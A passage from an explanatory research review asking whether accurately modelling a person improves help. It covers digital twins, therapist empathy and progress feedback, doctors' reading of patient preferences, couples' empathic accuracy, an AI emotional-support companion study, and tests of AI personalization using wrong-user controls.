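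Park and colleagues show how this can happen. The interview explicitly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave grounds to infer the answer to about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Not much material was necessary, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% after the researchers removed 80% of each transcript at random.

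Their results are also the strongest evidence that a newer model with relevant information can give more than a generic answer. Twins with both an interview and survey answers agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a twin that had no personal information 64% of the time. Twins with only demographics agreed with their own person 61% of the time and with the generic twin 75% of the time. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers founded a company that develops such simulations, and a fourth holds shares in it.

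The improvement did not extend to games in which participants divided real money or decided whether to cooperate. Twins given the interview and survey answers predicted these choices no better than the average choice did. Participants chose fairly consistently when they played again two weeks later, so their choices were predictable to some extent. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the twins choosing more rationally than people do, and suggest that observing what people do might help more than asking them about themselves.

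The records can contain more useful information than a language model uses. Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression, a simple method for weighing many pieces of information at once, on the same records that the twins had. In Twin-2K-500, it explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations, compared with 5.3% for the language model. In the follow-up studies, it explained 9.0%, compared with 4.4%. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question which details were relevant. A company with many users could learn in the same way, but only about choices that many of them have already made.

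Language models may be closing this gap on familiar subjects. In Park and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8% of responses without seeing other people's answers, about the same as the 72.6% matched by a statistical model that had also learned from those answers.

### How far survey results apply to an assistant

Predicting a person's survey answers is different from helping them. Survey researchers withhold the answer they want a twin to predict, while people who ask an assistant for help usually tell it at least part of what they want, and they can correct its mistakes. None of these studies measured whether a more accurate twin would have given the person it models better advice or a better draft.

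A twin can also miss what is distinctive about someone without doing that person much harm. A model of the average user is enough when nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as clear instructions for resetting a password, but not when people want different things and an assistant must choose for one of them.

In those cases, the results, like the earlier findings on requests about length, favour remembering specific things a user has said over building a general portrait of them. A specific request resembles an earlier answer to the same question, which was the best predictor in Twin-2K-500. The user's age, job and personality are more like the twins' profiles, which were little help in predicting how a person would answer a question unrelated to the profile.

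## Do therapists and doctors help more when they read people accurately?

Psychotherapy research comes closer to showing whether an accurate model of someone leads to better help than studies of digital twins do, because it records both how well therapists seem to understand their clients and whether the clients get better. Clients who feel understood tend to improve more, but there is much less evidence that they improve because their therapists read them accurately. Therapists also miss most of the clients who are getting worse, and telling therapists which clients these are helps a little.

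### Empathy and recovery

*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 82 groups of clients, 6,138 people in all. Therapists' empathy correlated 0.28 with how well their clients did, a moderately strong link for therapy research. This means that about 8% of the variation in outcomes goes with empathy (0.28 squared). The results varied a lot between studies.

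Most of these studies measured empathy by having someone rate it. In an earlier version of the review, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, compared ratings from three sources with a direct measure of accuracy:

| Measure of empathy | Average correlation with outcome | Sets of results |
|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observer's rating | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist's own rating | 0.20 | 11 |
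| Accuracy | 0.08 | 5 |

To measure accuracy, researchers typically asked therapists to fill in a personality questionnaire or a list of symptoms as they thought the client would, then compared their answers with the client's own. The correlation between accuracy and outcomes was 0.08, which was too small to distinguish from zero and significantly smaller than the correlation for clients' ratings. The 2018 review also found that ratings by clients, observers and therapists predicted outcomes better than accuracy did.

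Five sets of results are too few to rule out a modest benefit from accuracy. The measure also has the weakness Cronbach identified, since a therapist who knows how anxious people usually describe themselves will match most anxious clients' self-descriptions fairly well. None of the studies in the 2011 review used Ickes's method, in which people guess what someone was thinking at particular moments in a recording. The low correlation may partly reflect a poor measure.

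Still, Elliott and colleagues found no evidence that clients benefit when therapists correctly predict how clients see themselves. They advise therapists to treat their understanding of a client as tentative and be ready to correct it. They also warn that a therapist and client may disagree about whether the client has been understood. The studies they cite found only weak correlations between therapists' accuracy and clients' ratings of empathy.

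### Why the correlation doesn't show that empathy causes improvement

The influence could run the other way, since clients who are getting better may think more highly of their therapists. Some clients are also easier to empathise with. The 2011 review cites early research in which therapists showed more empathy to clients who had milder problems and were brighter, and those clients might have done better with any therapist.

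Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger, more recent study, *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*. They used software to rate 845,953 statements that 48 therapists made to 610 clients. The same therapist tended to show less empathy to clients who started out with worse symptoms. The software's empathy ratings had no significant link with how much symptoms eased. Clients did improve more with therapists who used more open questions and reflections (rewordings of what the client said). But among clients of the same therapist, those who got more of these did not improve more, so something else about the therapists who used them often may explain the difference.

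Clients' ratings of empathy are also hard to separate from liking the therapist. In the 2011 review, empathy ratings correlated 0.62 with ratings of the therapist's genuineness and 0.53 with ratings of the therapist's regard for the client. Some of the studies counted client satisfaction as an outcome, so a client who answered "my therapist understands me" and "I am satisfied with my therapy" may have been expressing much the same opinion twice.

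Randomly assigning clients to empathic and unempathic therapists could settle the matter, but Elliott and colleagues consider this unethical and impractical. The next best option is to follow the same clients over time, as *Dynamic empathy as a predictor of worry reduction in cognitive behavioral therapy* (2026) did with 84 adults with generalized anxiety disorder. Patients and therapists rated empathy after every other session, and patients rated their worry after every session. When patients felt more empathy from their therapists than usual, they worried less at the next session, even after the researchers allowed for earlier improvement. Worry did not fall in the same way when therapists thought they had offered more empathy than usual.

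This design compares patients with themselves, so differences in how generously patients rate can't explain the result. But something else in a good session, such as a useful exercise, could have made patients both feel understood and worry less.

### Reading a client's emotions from session to session

More recent studies measure how accurately therapists read things that change, such as a client's emotions. In *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions*, Atzil-Slonim, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues (2019) studied 93 clients and 62 therapists at a university clinic. After each session, clients rated the emotions they had felt during it, and therapists estimated those emotions. Clients also reported their symptoms before each session.

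The researchers distinguished between tracking changes in a client's feelings and judging their average level. Suppose a client's sadness over four sessions is 2, 4, 3 and 5. A therapist who estimates 4, 6, 5 and 7 tracks every change but overestimates the level by 2 points each time. Another therapist who estimates 3.5 at every session gets the average right but misses all the changes.

Therapists tracked both positive and negative emotions in their clients, but they tracked the negative ones better. They also tended to overestimate negative emotions and underestimate positive ones. They relied partly on their own feelings during the session to estimate their clients' feelings, which helped somewhat because the two were correlated.

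In one study, when therapists misjudged positive emotions, clients reported more symptoms before the next session. Bar-Ilan University's public summary of the study, *Empathic Accuracy in the Therapy Room* (2020), goes beyond this evidence when it concludes that reading emotions precisely improves treatment. Clients whose moods swing may be both harder to read and more likely to have a bad week, which could explain the result. Lazarus, Atzil-Slonim and colleagues support the first half of this explanation in *Clients' emotional instability and therapists' inferential flexibility predict therapists' session-by-session empathic accuracy* (2019), which found that therapists were worse at tracking clients with unstable emotions.

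Lazarus and colleagues also found that therapists tracked emotions better when their estimates varied more between sessions. Some of this is almost true by definition, since a therapist whose estimate stays the same can't track a mood that changes. But it is still a good reason not to form a view of someone early and keep it.

*Is Empathic Accuracy Enough?* (2023) studied 81 clients and 50 therapists and found that accuracy about negative emotions was associated with better session ratings, but accuracy about positive emotions was not. In the 2019 study, errors about positive emotions were associated with worse symptoms. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different outcomes and a session that a client values may not reduce symptoms. But they don't yet show which emotions a therapist most needs to read accurately.

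In the 2023 study, accuracy helped more when therapists used more exploratory techniques, which encourage clients to look further into what they feel. Using more directive techniques did not change how much accuracy helped. Knowing that a client is ashamed, for instance, may be of little use if the therapist then moves on to something else.

### Acting on an accurate reading

Therapists often try to show understanding with an empathic reflection, such as "it's hard for you to concentrate." In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) combined results from 43 groups of clients (2,710 people) and found almost no correlation, about 0.02 on average, between the use of reflections and their effectiveness. This held whether effectiveness was measured by what clients said next, their views of the session or how they were doing after therapy. Complex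 reflections, which add a guess about something the client hasn't said, did no better than simple ones.

These studies recorded whether or how often therapists reflected, but not how well, so a correct reflection and a clumsy one counted the same. The result shows that sounding understanding is not enough, but it doesn't show that accurate reflections are useless.

Elliott and colleagues illustrate the difference with two moments from the therapy of a client they call Paula. In one, she says she has become more assertive but worries about going too far. The therapist sums this up as a healthy balance between taking control and not being too aggressive, and Paula agrees warmly. In an earlier session, the therapist guesses at the self-criticism behind Paula's feelings of failure. Paula says nothing, sighs deeply, waits almost nine more seconds, then says no and gives her own explanation.

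The therapist could have recognised the silence and the sigh as disagreement. Elliott and colleagues recommend that therapists watch closely for lukewarm reactions, admit and correct their mistakes, and be more tentative the further a guess goes beyond what the client has said. An assistant that works through typed messages can easily follow the last recommendation, but it can't hear a sigh, and a user who disagrees may leave without saying so.

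A therapist can recover from missing something important. The 2011 review describes Mark, a 30-year-old waiter and aspiring actor with severe anxiety. In the first few sessions, he kept suggesting that his early relationship with his parents had something to do with it. His therapist did not usually work with the past and failed to follow this up. When she did, Mark realised how neglected he had felt as a child, and his anxiety decreased over the following sessions. One case can't show what made him better, but the therapist was able to change her approach because Mark kept raising the subject.

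Even when a therapist reads a client correctly, the most comforting response may not be the most helpful. *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science* (Nook and Zaki, 2026) divides empathy into sharing someone's feelings, working out what they think and feel, and wanting them to be well. Only the second is a matter of accuracy. In exposure therapy, clients face what they fear, and a therapist who shares too much of that fear may reassure them or ease off. This brings relief but can strengthen the client's belief that they can't cope. Nook and Zaki cite studies in which therapists who described themselves as more empathic carried out exposure therapy less well. They argue that a therapist should understand how frightened the client is without sharing so much of the fear that it interferes with treatment.

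### Therapists often fail to notice that a client is getting worse

Whether a client is getting better or worse is among the most important things for a therapist to know. Yet *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005) found that clinicians could rarely predict which clients therapy would fail to help. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, 7.6% of the study's 550 clients (about 42) were worse off at the end of treatment. Although the researchers had told the therapists to expect about 8%, licensed therapists identified none of these clients and trainees identified one.

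These therapists could still have claimed high accuracy, because when only 7.6% of clients get worse, predicting that none will is correct 92.4% of the time. But that prediction doesn't help identify the people who need a different treatment.

The therapists had missed nearly everyone who ended up worse, but a formal method flagged 85% of them by the third session. Clients filled in a questionnaire about how they were doing, and a set of rules compared their scores with the progress clients normally make. The 85% doesn't account for false alarms, and a method that flagged everybody would score 100%, so we can't tell from this figure alone how well the rules separated clients who got worse from those who didn't.

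The rules compare a client's latest report with the usual course of recovery to detect when the client departs from it. They rely on accuracy about the average person and on what the client reports, not on a deep understanding of the client.

Spotting a decline that has already happened should be easier than predicting one. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) examined the notes therapists wrote after 70 sessions at a university counselling centre. Before each session, the client had scored at least 14 points worse on a symptom questionnaire than at the start of therapy, enough to count as a reliable change. Only 21% of the notes recorded that the client had got worse, and 59% contained nothing about progress. The researchers also examined 41 cases in which the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session, and the notes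 recorded a decline in 32% of them.

Therapists don't write down everything they notice, so the true rates may be higher. Many also couldn't easily see the scores during the session, because they often entered the data afterwards. In a separate survey, Hatfield and colleagues asked American psychologists how they know a client is getting worse. Of the 36 who gave usable answers, 17 mentioned what clients tell them, 13 mentioned their own observations of symptoms, and only four mentioned a rating scale.

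### Correcting a wrong model

If therapists often miss a patient's decline, telling them about it should help. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Some therapists regularly received their patients' questionnaire scores during treatment, and others treated patients as usual. Feedback reduced symptoms by an extra 0.15 standard deviations, so the average patient in the feedback group did better than about 56% of the comparison group.

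Feedback also reduced dropout, from 24.5% to 20.9%. The share of patients who got worse was 4.6% with feedback and 5.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the measured benefit may come from the questionnaires, because patients who regularly discuss one with a therapist may start to answer it differently. The effect was 0.19 when researchers judged the outcome with the same questionnaire they had used for feedback, but only 0.08 when they added a separate measure.

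For patients who were not progressing as expected, the kind of feedback made a clear difference:

| What the therapist received | Extra symptom reduction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Scores alone | 0.04 |
| Scores compared with expected recovery | 0.12 |
| The comparison, plus tools for finding out what was wrong | 0.36 |

Comparing a patient's score with expected recovery shows the therapist whether there is a problem, which a raw score leaves them to work out. But a therapist who learns that treatment isn't working still has to find out why. The tools in the last row cover possible reasons, such as the patient's motivation and relationship with the therapist. The types of feedback were tested in different studies, which may differ in other ways too, so the table is weaker evidence than a trial that compared them directly.

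Feedback also has to change what therapists do. De Jong and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which only half of the therapists actively used the reports, and only their patients benefited. Feedback may be most useful to therapists who would otherwise do worst. An analysis of six trials with 131 therapists, *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists*, found that when therapists received feedback, patients' outcomes depended less on which therapist they had.

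No trial in this group compared correcting a therapist's beliefs with giving the therapist a better understanding at the start, so the case for correction is indirect. A short questionnaire identified clients who were getting worse when therapists, despite training and weeks of conversation, did not, and acting on the results helped a little. A good first impression can't replace these checks, because a client's later decline may not be visible at the first meeting. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is to check whether its earlier help worked and, when it didn't, to ask what went wrong.

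### What patients want from their doctors

A doctor can identify a disease correctly and still be wrong about what the patient wants done about it. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis*, call this a misdiagnosis of preferences. In the breast cancer research they cite, doctors believed that 71% of patients would rate keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did.

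These doctors were wrong about patients in general, so a survey of earlier patients would have improved their guesses, but it would not have told them whether the next patient was one of the few who put keeping the breast first. Patients split about 59 to 41 on length of life, so even the correct average is a poor guide to any one patient.

A doctor who correctly predicts what a patient would say today may still recommend a treatment the patient would not want after learning more about it. Mulley and colleagues cite a study of men with benign prostate disease in which 40% fewer preferred surgery once they knew about the risk to their sex lives.

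Mulley and colleagues therefore suggest that doctors treat their view of a patient's preferences as a provisional diagnosis. In their approach, doctors put aside their own assumptions, start from what is known about similar patients, and then correct that starting point by talking through the options with the patient.

Decision aids support that conversation. They are leaflets, videos or online tools that set out the options with their benefits and harms, and help people work out which of these matter most to them. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, combined 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care:

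- People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge about their options.
- They were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks.
- They were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. If 40 out of 100 patients would do so under usual care, for example, about 70 would with an aid.

The last result comes from 21 of the trials and is less certain than the other two. The aids made no clear difference to how much people regretted their decisions. Consultations lasted about a minute and a half longer when doctors used the aids during them.

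The effects of decision aids are larger and better established than any found in research on therapists' accuracy, though they concern the quality of a decision, not recovery from an illness. Decision aids mostly improve the patient's understanding of the options, and the doctor may learn about the patient only from the conversation that follows. When someone can understand the options and choose for themselves, a helper can serve them well with a fairly rough idea of what they will choose. The helper still has to know which options to describe and whether the person has understood them.

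## Is feeling understood the same as being understood?

Feeling understood is not the same as being understood, and the two were unrelated in the study of couples that compared them most directly. Psychotherapy research hinted at this difference, since clients' ratings of empathy predicted recovery better than therapists' measured accuracy did. Some studies of couples examine the gap more closely by measuring both accuracy and perceived understanding, which is a person's sense of being understood, whether or not they are. Two studies from 2026 found a similar gap with AI systems. An assistant's developers can easily ask users whether they felt understood, so it matters how well the answers indicate actual understanding.

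### Accuracy and satisfaction in couples

*Empathic accuracy and relationship satisfaction* (Sened, Lavidor and colleagues, 2017) combined 21 studies with 2,739 participants. All used Ickes's test of empathic accuracy or a variation on it. Couples who read each other more accurately were slightly more satisfied. The correlation was 0.134, which means that less than 2% of the variation in satisfaction is associated with accuracy.

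The link was stronger for negative emotions (0.171) than for positive ones (0.068, which could be chance). It was also stronger in relationships of moderate length, perhaps because accuracy matters most while a couple is still settling in. Neither gender nor the details of the method made a difference. In *Seeing bad does good*, Rafaeli, Gadassi and colleagues similarly found from couples' daily diaries that accuracy about a partner's negative moods was more closely related to how people felt about the relationship than accuracy about positive moods was.

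These correlations don't show that accuracy makes couples happier. Happy partners may read each other more accurately because they pay more attention or say more openly what they feel.

*Are Empathic People Better Adjusted?*, a study of 1,126 Canadian undergraduates and 2,205 people who knew them, suggests that accuracy has some value in relationships. Students who were better at recognising emotions had more satisfying relationships, according to both the students and the people who knew them. Students who merely believed they were good at it did not, although they were more satisfied with their lives. However, the study tested general skill, and someone who is good at recognising emotions can still misread a particular partner.

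### Feeling understood without being known

For *Investigating the role of two types of understanding in relationship well-being* (2009), Pollmann and Finkenauer visited 199 newlywed couples in the Netherlands about two months after the wedding and again nine months later. Partners rated how well they understood each other. Each also answered questions about themselves and guessed the other's answers. The questions covered personality, forgiveness, which of 12 restaurant dishes they would order, and what they had done for or to each other in the past week.

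The couples did know each other to some extent. On average, they guessed about nine of the 12 dishes correctly, compared with the six expected by chance. But people whose partners knew them well did not feel better understood than people whose partners knew them badly. People who felt they understood their partner did not know more about them, either.

Only the feeling of understanding was clearly linked to how the relationship was going. Together, feeling understood and feeling that one understood the other explained 23% to 28% of the variation in how well the couple got on, how intimate they felt and how much they trusted each other. These feelings also predicted changes over the next nine months, though less strongly. But only three of 42 tests linked either partner's knowledge to the state of the relationship at the first visit, and chance alone would produce about two.

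Knowledge of a partner may still matter, for two reasons. First, the same person reported both feeling understood and being happy with the relationship, so a generally contented person would score high on both. Second, the measures of knowledge were narrow. People who knew their partner's taste in food were no more likely than others to know their partner's personality, so no single quiz could measure how well people knew each other. People could also score well on the personality and forgiveness measures by knowing what people in general are like, which may have hidden an effect of knowing their partner in particular.

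*Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction* (Schroeder and Fishbach, 2024) suggests why feeling understood matters so much. It reports seven studies with 2,036 people. In one, 406 people rated how well a parent or sibling knew things such as their mood and life goals, and how well they knew the same things about that relative. Feeling known predicted satisfaction with the relationship better than feeling that they knew the relative. Schroeder and Fishbach think this is because people want support, and someone has to know them to give it. Consistent with this, feeling known had no such advantage in relationships where people received little support. The studies measured only what people believed, not how accurately they were known.

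Some errors may even go along with feeling understood. Genzer, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception*, found that people tend to think others feel worse than they say they do, whether they read about an experience, watch a video or talk live. In three weeks of daily diaries from 100 couples who had recently had their first child, people found their partners most responsive when the partner slightly overestimated their negative emotions. They rated partners lower when the partner underestimated their distress or made a large error in either direction. Yet in the researchers' survey of 403 people in Britain, respondents said they would prefer others to judge the intensity of their emotions accurately.

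The pattern reversed for positive emotions, where people gave higher ratings to partners who underestimated those emotions. Mood could partly explain both results. On a good day, someone has a lot of happiness and little distress for a partner to miss, and may also think better of their partner. The diaries therefore show only that the reading that pleases people most need not be the most accurate one, not that a helper should exaggerate people's distress.

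### When accuracy hurts

Couples sometimes have a reason not to read each other well. In an experiment published in 1995, Simpson, Ickes and Blackstone had dating partners rate the attractiveness of other people in front of each other. Each partner then watched the recording and tried to infer what the other had been thinking and feeling. Couples who were close but insecure about their relationship, and who had rated highly attractive people, were the least accurate. The effect was explained by how threatening they found the situation.

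Psychologists call this motivated inaccuracy, because failing to notice a partner's interest in someone else protects a relationship that a person values and fears losing. Another, simpler explanation is that worried people find it harder to concentrate on someone else's thoughts. But other studies suggest that people have a reason to avoid accuracy. Pollmann and Finkenauer describe research in which people who more accurately inferred their partner's negative thoughts about the relationship felt less close.

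But Sened and colleagues found that accuracy about unpleasant emotions was, on average, associated with greater satisfaction. Le, Côté and colleagues (2020), in *The Distinct Effects of Empathic Accuracy for a Romantic Partner's Appeasement*, tried to explain the mixed results by separating two kinds of negative emotion. They expected that noticing shame, guilt or embarrassment would help, because these emotions suggest that someone is sorry, and that noticing anger or contempt would do damage, because these suggest blame.

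The researchers filmed 111 couples while one partner asked the other to change something, such as exercising more or using the phone less. The partners then swapped roles. After each conversation, both rated their own emotions and their partner's. The researchers combined ratings from the couple and from observers to measure how well the conversation had gone for the relationship.

Conversations went better when people's partners read their shame, guilt and embarrassment accurately, as Le and colleagues had predicted. Reading anger accurately made no detectable difference, which they had not predicted. Conversations went worse when people felt more anger, whether or not their partners read it correctly. An analysis that only compared accurate with inaccurate couples would have ignored how angry people were, so it could easily have confused the level of anger with how accurately partners read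 it.

Even for shame and guilt, accuracy did not make people more willing to change. And when the researchers accounted for how serious the issue was, conversations went best when the person being asked to change slightly underestimated how guilty or embarrassed the other felt. That is the opposite of the pattern in the new parents' diaries, so there seems to be no general rule about which way it is better to err.

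### Do these reasons apply to an assistant?

Most of the reasons accuracy hurts couples depend on what the person reading their partner stands to lose. Someone who notices that their partner is attracted to a stranger may lose their peace of mind. An assistant has no such relationship to protect, so the finding about motivated inaccuracy gives it no reason to overlook a user's boredom or annoyance with its answers.

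The benefit of noticing guilt also doesn't transfer directly to an AI assistant. In the couples' conversations that Le and colleagues studied, one partner's guilt could reassure the other that the guilty partner cared. A user who feels guilty about missing a deadline isn't trying to make peace with the assistant. Noticing the guilt accurately may still help the assistant choose its tone or suggest an apology to the person who was waiting, but the study provides no evidence for that.

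The gap between feeling understood and being known does seem likely to carry over to AI assistants. If people value feeling known because it leads them to expect support, as Schroeder and Fishbach think, they have the same reason to value feeling known by an assistant, whose purpose is to support them. Most users can't inspect what an assistant believes about them, so they have to judge its understanding from its replies, and a warm, fluent reply can be based on a wrong guess.

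### Two weeks with an emotional-support companion

*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly than the research on couples can, using an AI companion of the same name that talks people through events in their day. The researchers recruited 24 American adults, and 19 completed the 14-day study. None were receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment, and their average age was 25. They completed 1,093 sessions, or about 58 each.

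Each session followed the same steps:

1. The participant typed or spoke a description of something that had happened.
2. The system estimated how pleasant the participant's feelings were, how keyed up they were (psychologists call this arousal) and how much in control they felt. It worked from the text of the description, background information about the participant and a short memory of earlier sessions.
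3. The participant rated the same three things on 9-point scales, without seeing the estimates.
4. The system chose a way to help, such as changing the situation or looking at it differently, and discussed it with the participant. Half of the sessions took less than three minutes.
5. The participant rated their feelings again, then rated how well the companion had understood them on a 7-point scale. A rating of 4 or lower prompted them to correct it.

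| What the system estimated | Correlation with self-reports | Average error, in scale points | Correct about high or low | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.68 | 1.20 | 78% | 52% |
| Sense of control | 0.54 | 1.30 | 72% | 50% |
| Arousal | 0.24 | 1.65 | 62% | 55% |

The system judged pleasantness well and arousal badly. This makes sense for a system that works from text, because a description of tomorrow's exam usually shows that the exam is unwelcome but may not show whether the writer is panicking or resigned. When participants spoke, the system received only a transcript, without their tone of voice. Eight participants said that the companion misjudged how intense their feelings were, and one said that it took them "way too extreme."

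Much of the accuracy about pleasantness may come from predicting how the average person would feel, since most people dislike failing an exam. The same language model scored nearly as high (0.64) without PAIR's step-by-step reasoning about how events cause emotions.

Participants generally felt understood, with an average rating of 5.45 out of 7, but these ratings were little related to the accuracy of the estimates. For pleasantness, the plausible range for the correlation between feeling understood and the size of the error was −0.17 to 0.15. That rules out a strong link, but not one as weak as the link between accuracy and satisfaction that Sened and colleagues found in couples.

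Part of the explanation is that the ratings and the estimates measured different things. Participants said they felt understood when the companion clarified their situation, often with a follow-up question, and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. They often corrected its facts, its memory or the kind of help it offered, rather than its reading of their emotions. Someone can therefore feel understood because the companion identified why they were upset, even if its estimate of how upset they were was two points off. The study shows that accurate numerical estimates of emotion aren't what makes people feel understood, but other kinds of error may still affect how understood they feel.

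Participants' mood tended to improve more when they felt better understood, with a correlation of 0.13 between perceived understanding and the rise in pleasantness. Pleasantness rose by about half a point during the average session. It fell by an average of 0.27 points in sessions where participants corrected the companion, and rose by an average of 0.56 in the others.

It isn't clear whether feeling understood improved participants' moods or better moods made them feel understood. They rated their mood and the companion's understanding at the end of the same conversation, so people who had cheered up may have judged the companion more kindly. The study also had no control group, such as people who only kept a diary. Moods that start very low tend to recover anyway, and one participant said that just writing a problem down made it feel smaller. There were only 19 participants, most of them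 already familiar with AI, so the results may not hold for other users.

Participants found the companion more helpful in the second week, and at the end of the two weeks they gave it an average of 5.37 out of 7 for learning about them over time. But its errors about pleasantness did not fall significantly. Twelve participants said that it forgot things, and nine said that their corrections didn't last or that they eventually stopped making them. The system may have learned something that doesn't show up in the figures, because participants wrote about 3% less each day, which gave it less information. Even so, a person's sense that an assistant is getting to know them is weak evidence that its predictions about them are improving.

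### Preferring a description that predicts no better

PAIR's users never saw its estimates. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) showed people what a system had concluded about them and asked which of two descriptions was better. In one experiment, 449 people chose between films 20 times. In another, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable action in 20 everyday moral dilemmas.

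After each choice, some participants saw the system's guesses about their preferences, for example that they love emotional films. One group could keep or remove each guess, and another could change its strength on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love." At the end, everyone in these groups compared two summaries of their preferences, one based only on their choices and the other based on their choices and feedback. The researchers separately tested how well each version predicted choices it had not learned from.

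| Choices | Feedback on each guess | Change in accuracy from using feedback, in percentage points | Preference for the summary with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | Change the strength | +2.6 | +1.37 |
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas | Change the strength | +2.3 | +0.64 |

In the last column, zero means no preference between the summaries. Every group preferred the summary with feedback. For films, the people who could only keep or remove guesses clearly preferred it, even though the feedback hadn't made the predictions more accurate. The feedback that improved predictions most, on moral dilemmas, led to the weakest preference.

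The mismatch appeared in only one of four groups, which isn't enough to conclude that people can't recognise an accurate description of themselves. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned the system's settings for the accuracy test after participants had judged the summaries.

Still, there are good reasons to expect such mismatches. People who remove the guesses they dislike will recognise themselves in what is left, because the summary is now closer to how they see themselves. That may not match how they choose. Someone who thinks they love serious drama may reject the guess that they like action films, approve the edited summary and then pick an action film on Friday night. An assistant choosing the film would have to decide whether to follow their self-image or their actual choices, and their approval of the summary wouldn't be enough to decide that.

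### What satisfaction ratings can show about accuracy

A satisfaction rating is good evidence of how a person experienced the help, which matters in its own right. People who feel misunderstood may also stop explaining themselves or stop using the assistant. But a high rating is poor evidence that the assistant's model of the user is accurate. For example, PAIR's users felt well understood by a system that could barely detect whether they were keyed up or calm.

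Ratings by outsiders are even weaker evidence of whether a person was understood. In *HEART* (2026), people compared replies to someone seeking emotional support. They preferred replies written by language models in 47% of comparisons and replies written by people in 36%, and the rest were ties. These judges could assess whether a reply sounded caring and fitted the conversation, but because they were not the person seeking support, they had no way to check whether it was right about what that person felt or needed.

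Developers learn more from low ratings than from high ones, provided that the user explains them. "You forgot that I left that job" identifies a false belief that the assistant can correct. A low score alone could mean that the assistant misread the user, or that it read them correctly and gave an unwelcome answer. Users also can't complain about false beliefs they don't notice, such as a wrong guess about their income that leads the assistant to leave out some options.

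To find out whether an assistant's model of a user is accurate, developers need to test its predictions against something the user hasn't told the assistant, such as which of two drafts they will choose. They can also adapt the shuffling test that Ahn and colleagues used on digital twins, by showing users a summary written about somebody else alongside their own. If users like the stranger's summary as much as their own, their approval isn't evidence that the assistant's model of them is accurate.

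## Does knowing the user improve an AI assistant's help?

Knowing the user can improve an assistant's help, but many of the reported gains don't depend on the assistant knowing that particular user. Answers often improve because a profile reveals the topic, or because researchers have trained or told the assistant to suit people in general. Knowledge of the individual helps most when it changes which answer is right and the assistant acts on it.

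### Three answers to compare

Suppose an AI assistant has a profile of Priya as a nervous cook with two small children, and she asks it for a dinner recipe. To find out whether the profile helps, researchers need to compare an answer written without a profile, one with Priya's, and one with a stranger's.

If an assistant gives a better answer with Priya's profile than without it, the profile has helped. But an assistant given any profile may write clearer steps and offer more substitutions, which most cooks would welcome. Researchers can conclude that something true of Priya made the difference only if her profile also produces a better answer than a stranger's profile does. This comparison is called a wrong-user control.

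Researchers also need to compare results from the stranger's profile with results from no profile. If the stranger loves very hot curries, that profile could make Priya's recipe worse. A large gap between the results from her profile and the stranger's would then partly measure the harm done by the wrong profile.

*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models gave better answers when told the user's state. The models received invented percentages for the user's readiness, focus and steadiness, along with an instruction to adapt. Two raters, who knew the user's supposed state but were not the users, compared the answers. On a scale where 50 means no preference, answers written with the correct state scored between 55 and 77 against answers written with none, and three of these eight results were clearly above chance. Against answers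 written with a wrong state, they scored between 47 and 67, and none of the results was clearly above chance.

Each score is based on only about 30 comparisons, so the study could have missed a real benefit from the correct state. It also had no condition that included the instruction to adapt but left out the percentages, so the instruction alone may explain the gain. The researchers work for the company that developed these measures of a user's state.

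### Knowing the user or knowing the topic

A randomly chosen stranger usually has different interests from the user, so the wrong-user control can exaggerate how much an assistant knows about the individual. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a system that sorts news articles into 15 categories. The researchers gave the system each article with six others from the same user's history, then replaced those six in various ways.

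| History supplied | Articles sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and similar in content | 78.4% |
| None, in a system trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in a system trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

With the user's own history, the system scored only 2.3 points higher than a system that had never used histories. It scored 10.1 points higher than it did with a random user's history, but that comparison overstates the benefit of personalization because most of the gap came from the random history making the system worse. Hiding the history from a system trained to rely on it also exaggerates the benefit, because that system has not been trained to work without one.

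Most of the gap also came from the topics. When the system was given only the category labels of the six articles, it scored 8.7 points higher with the user's own labels than with a random user's, which was 86% of the original gap. When the researchers matched the replacement articles on category and content, the advantage of the user's own history fell to 0.9 points, and one of their two statistical methods could not rule out chance. For users whose histories were not in the training data, the advantage over a similar user's history was 0.65 points, which could also be chance.

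The topics someone writes about are still information about them, and an assistant may serve a new user well by knowing which other users they resemble. But these results don't show that the system learned how a user differs from other people with the same interests.

### How little information is enough

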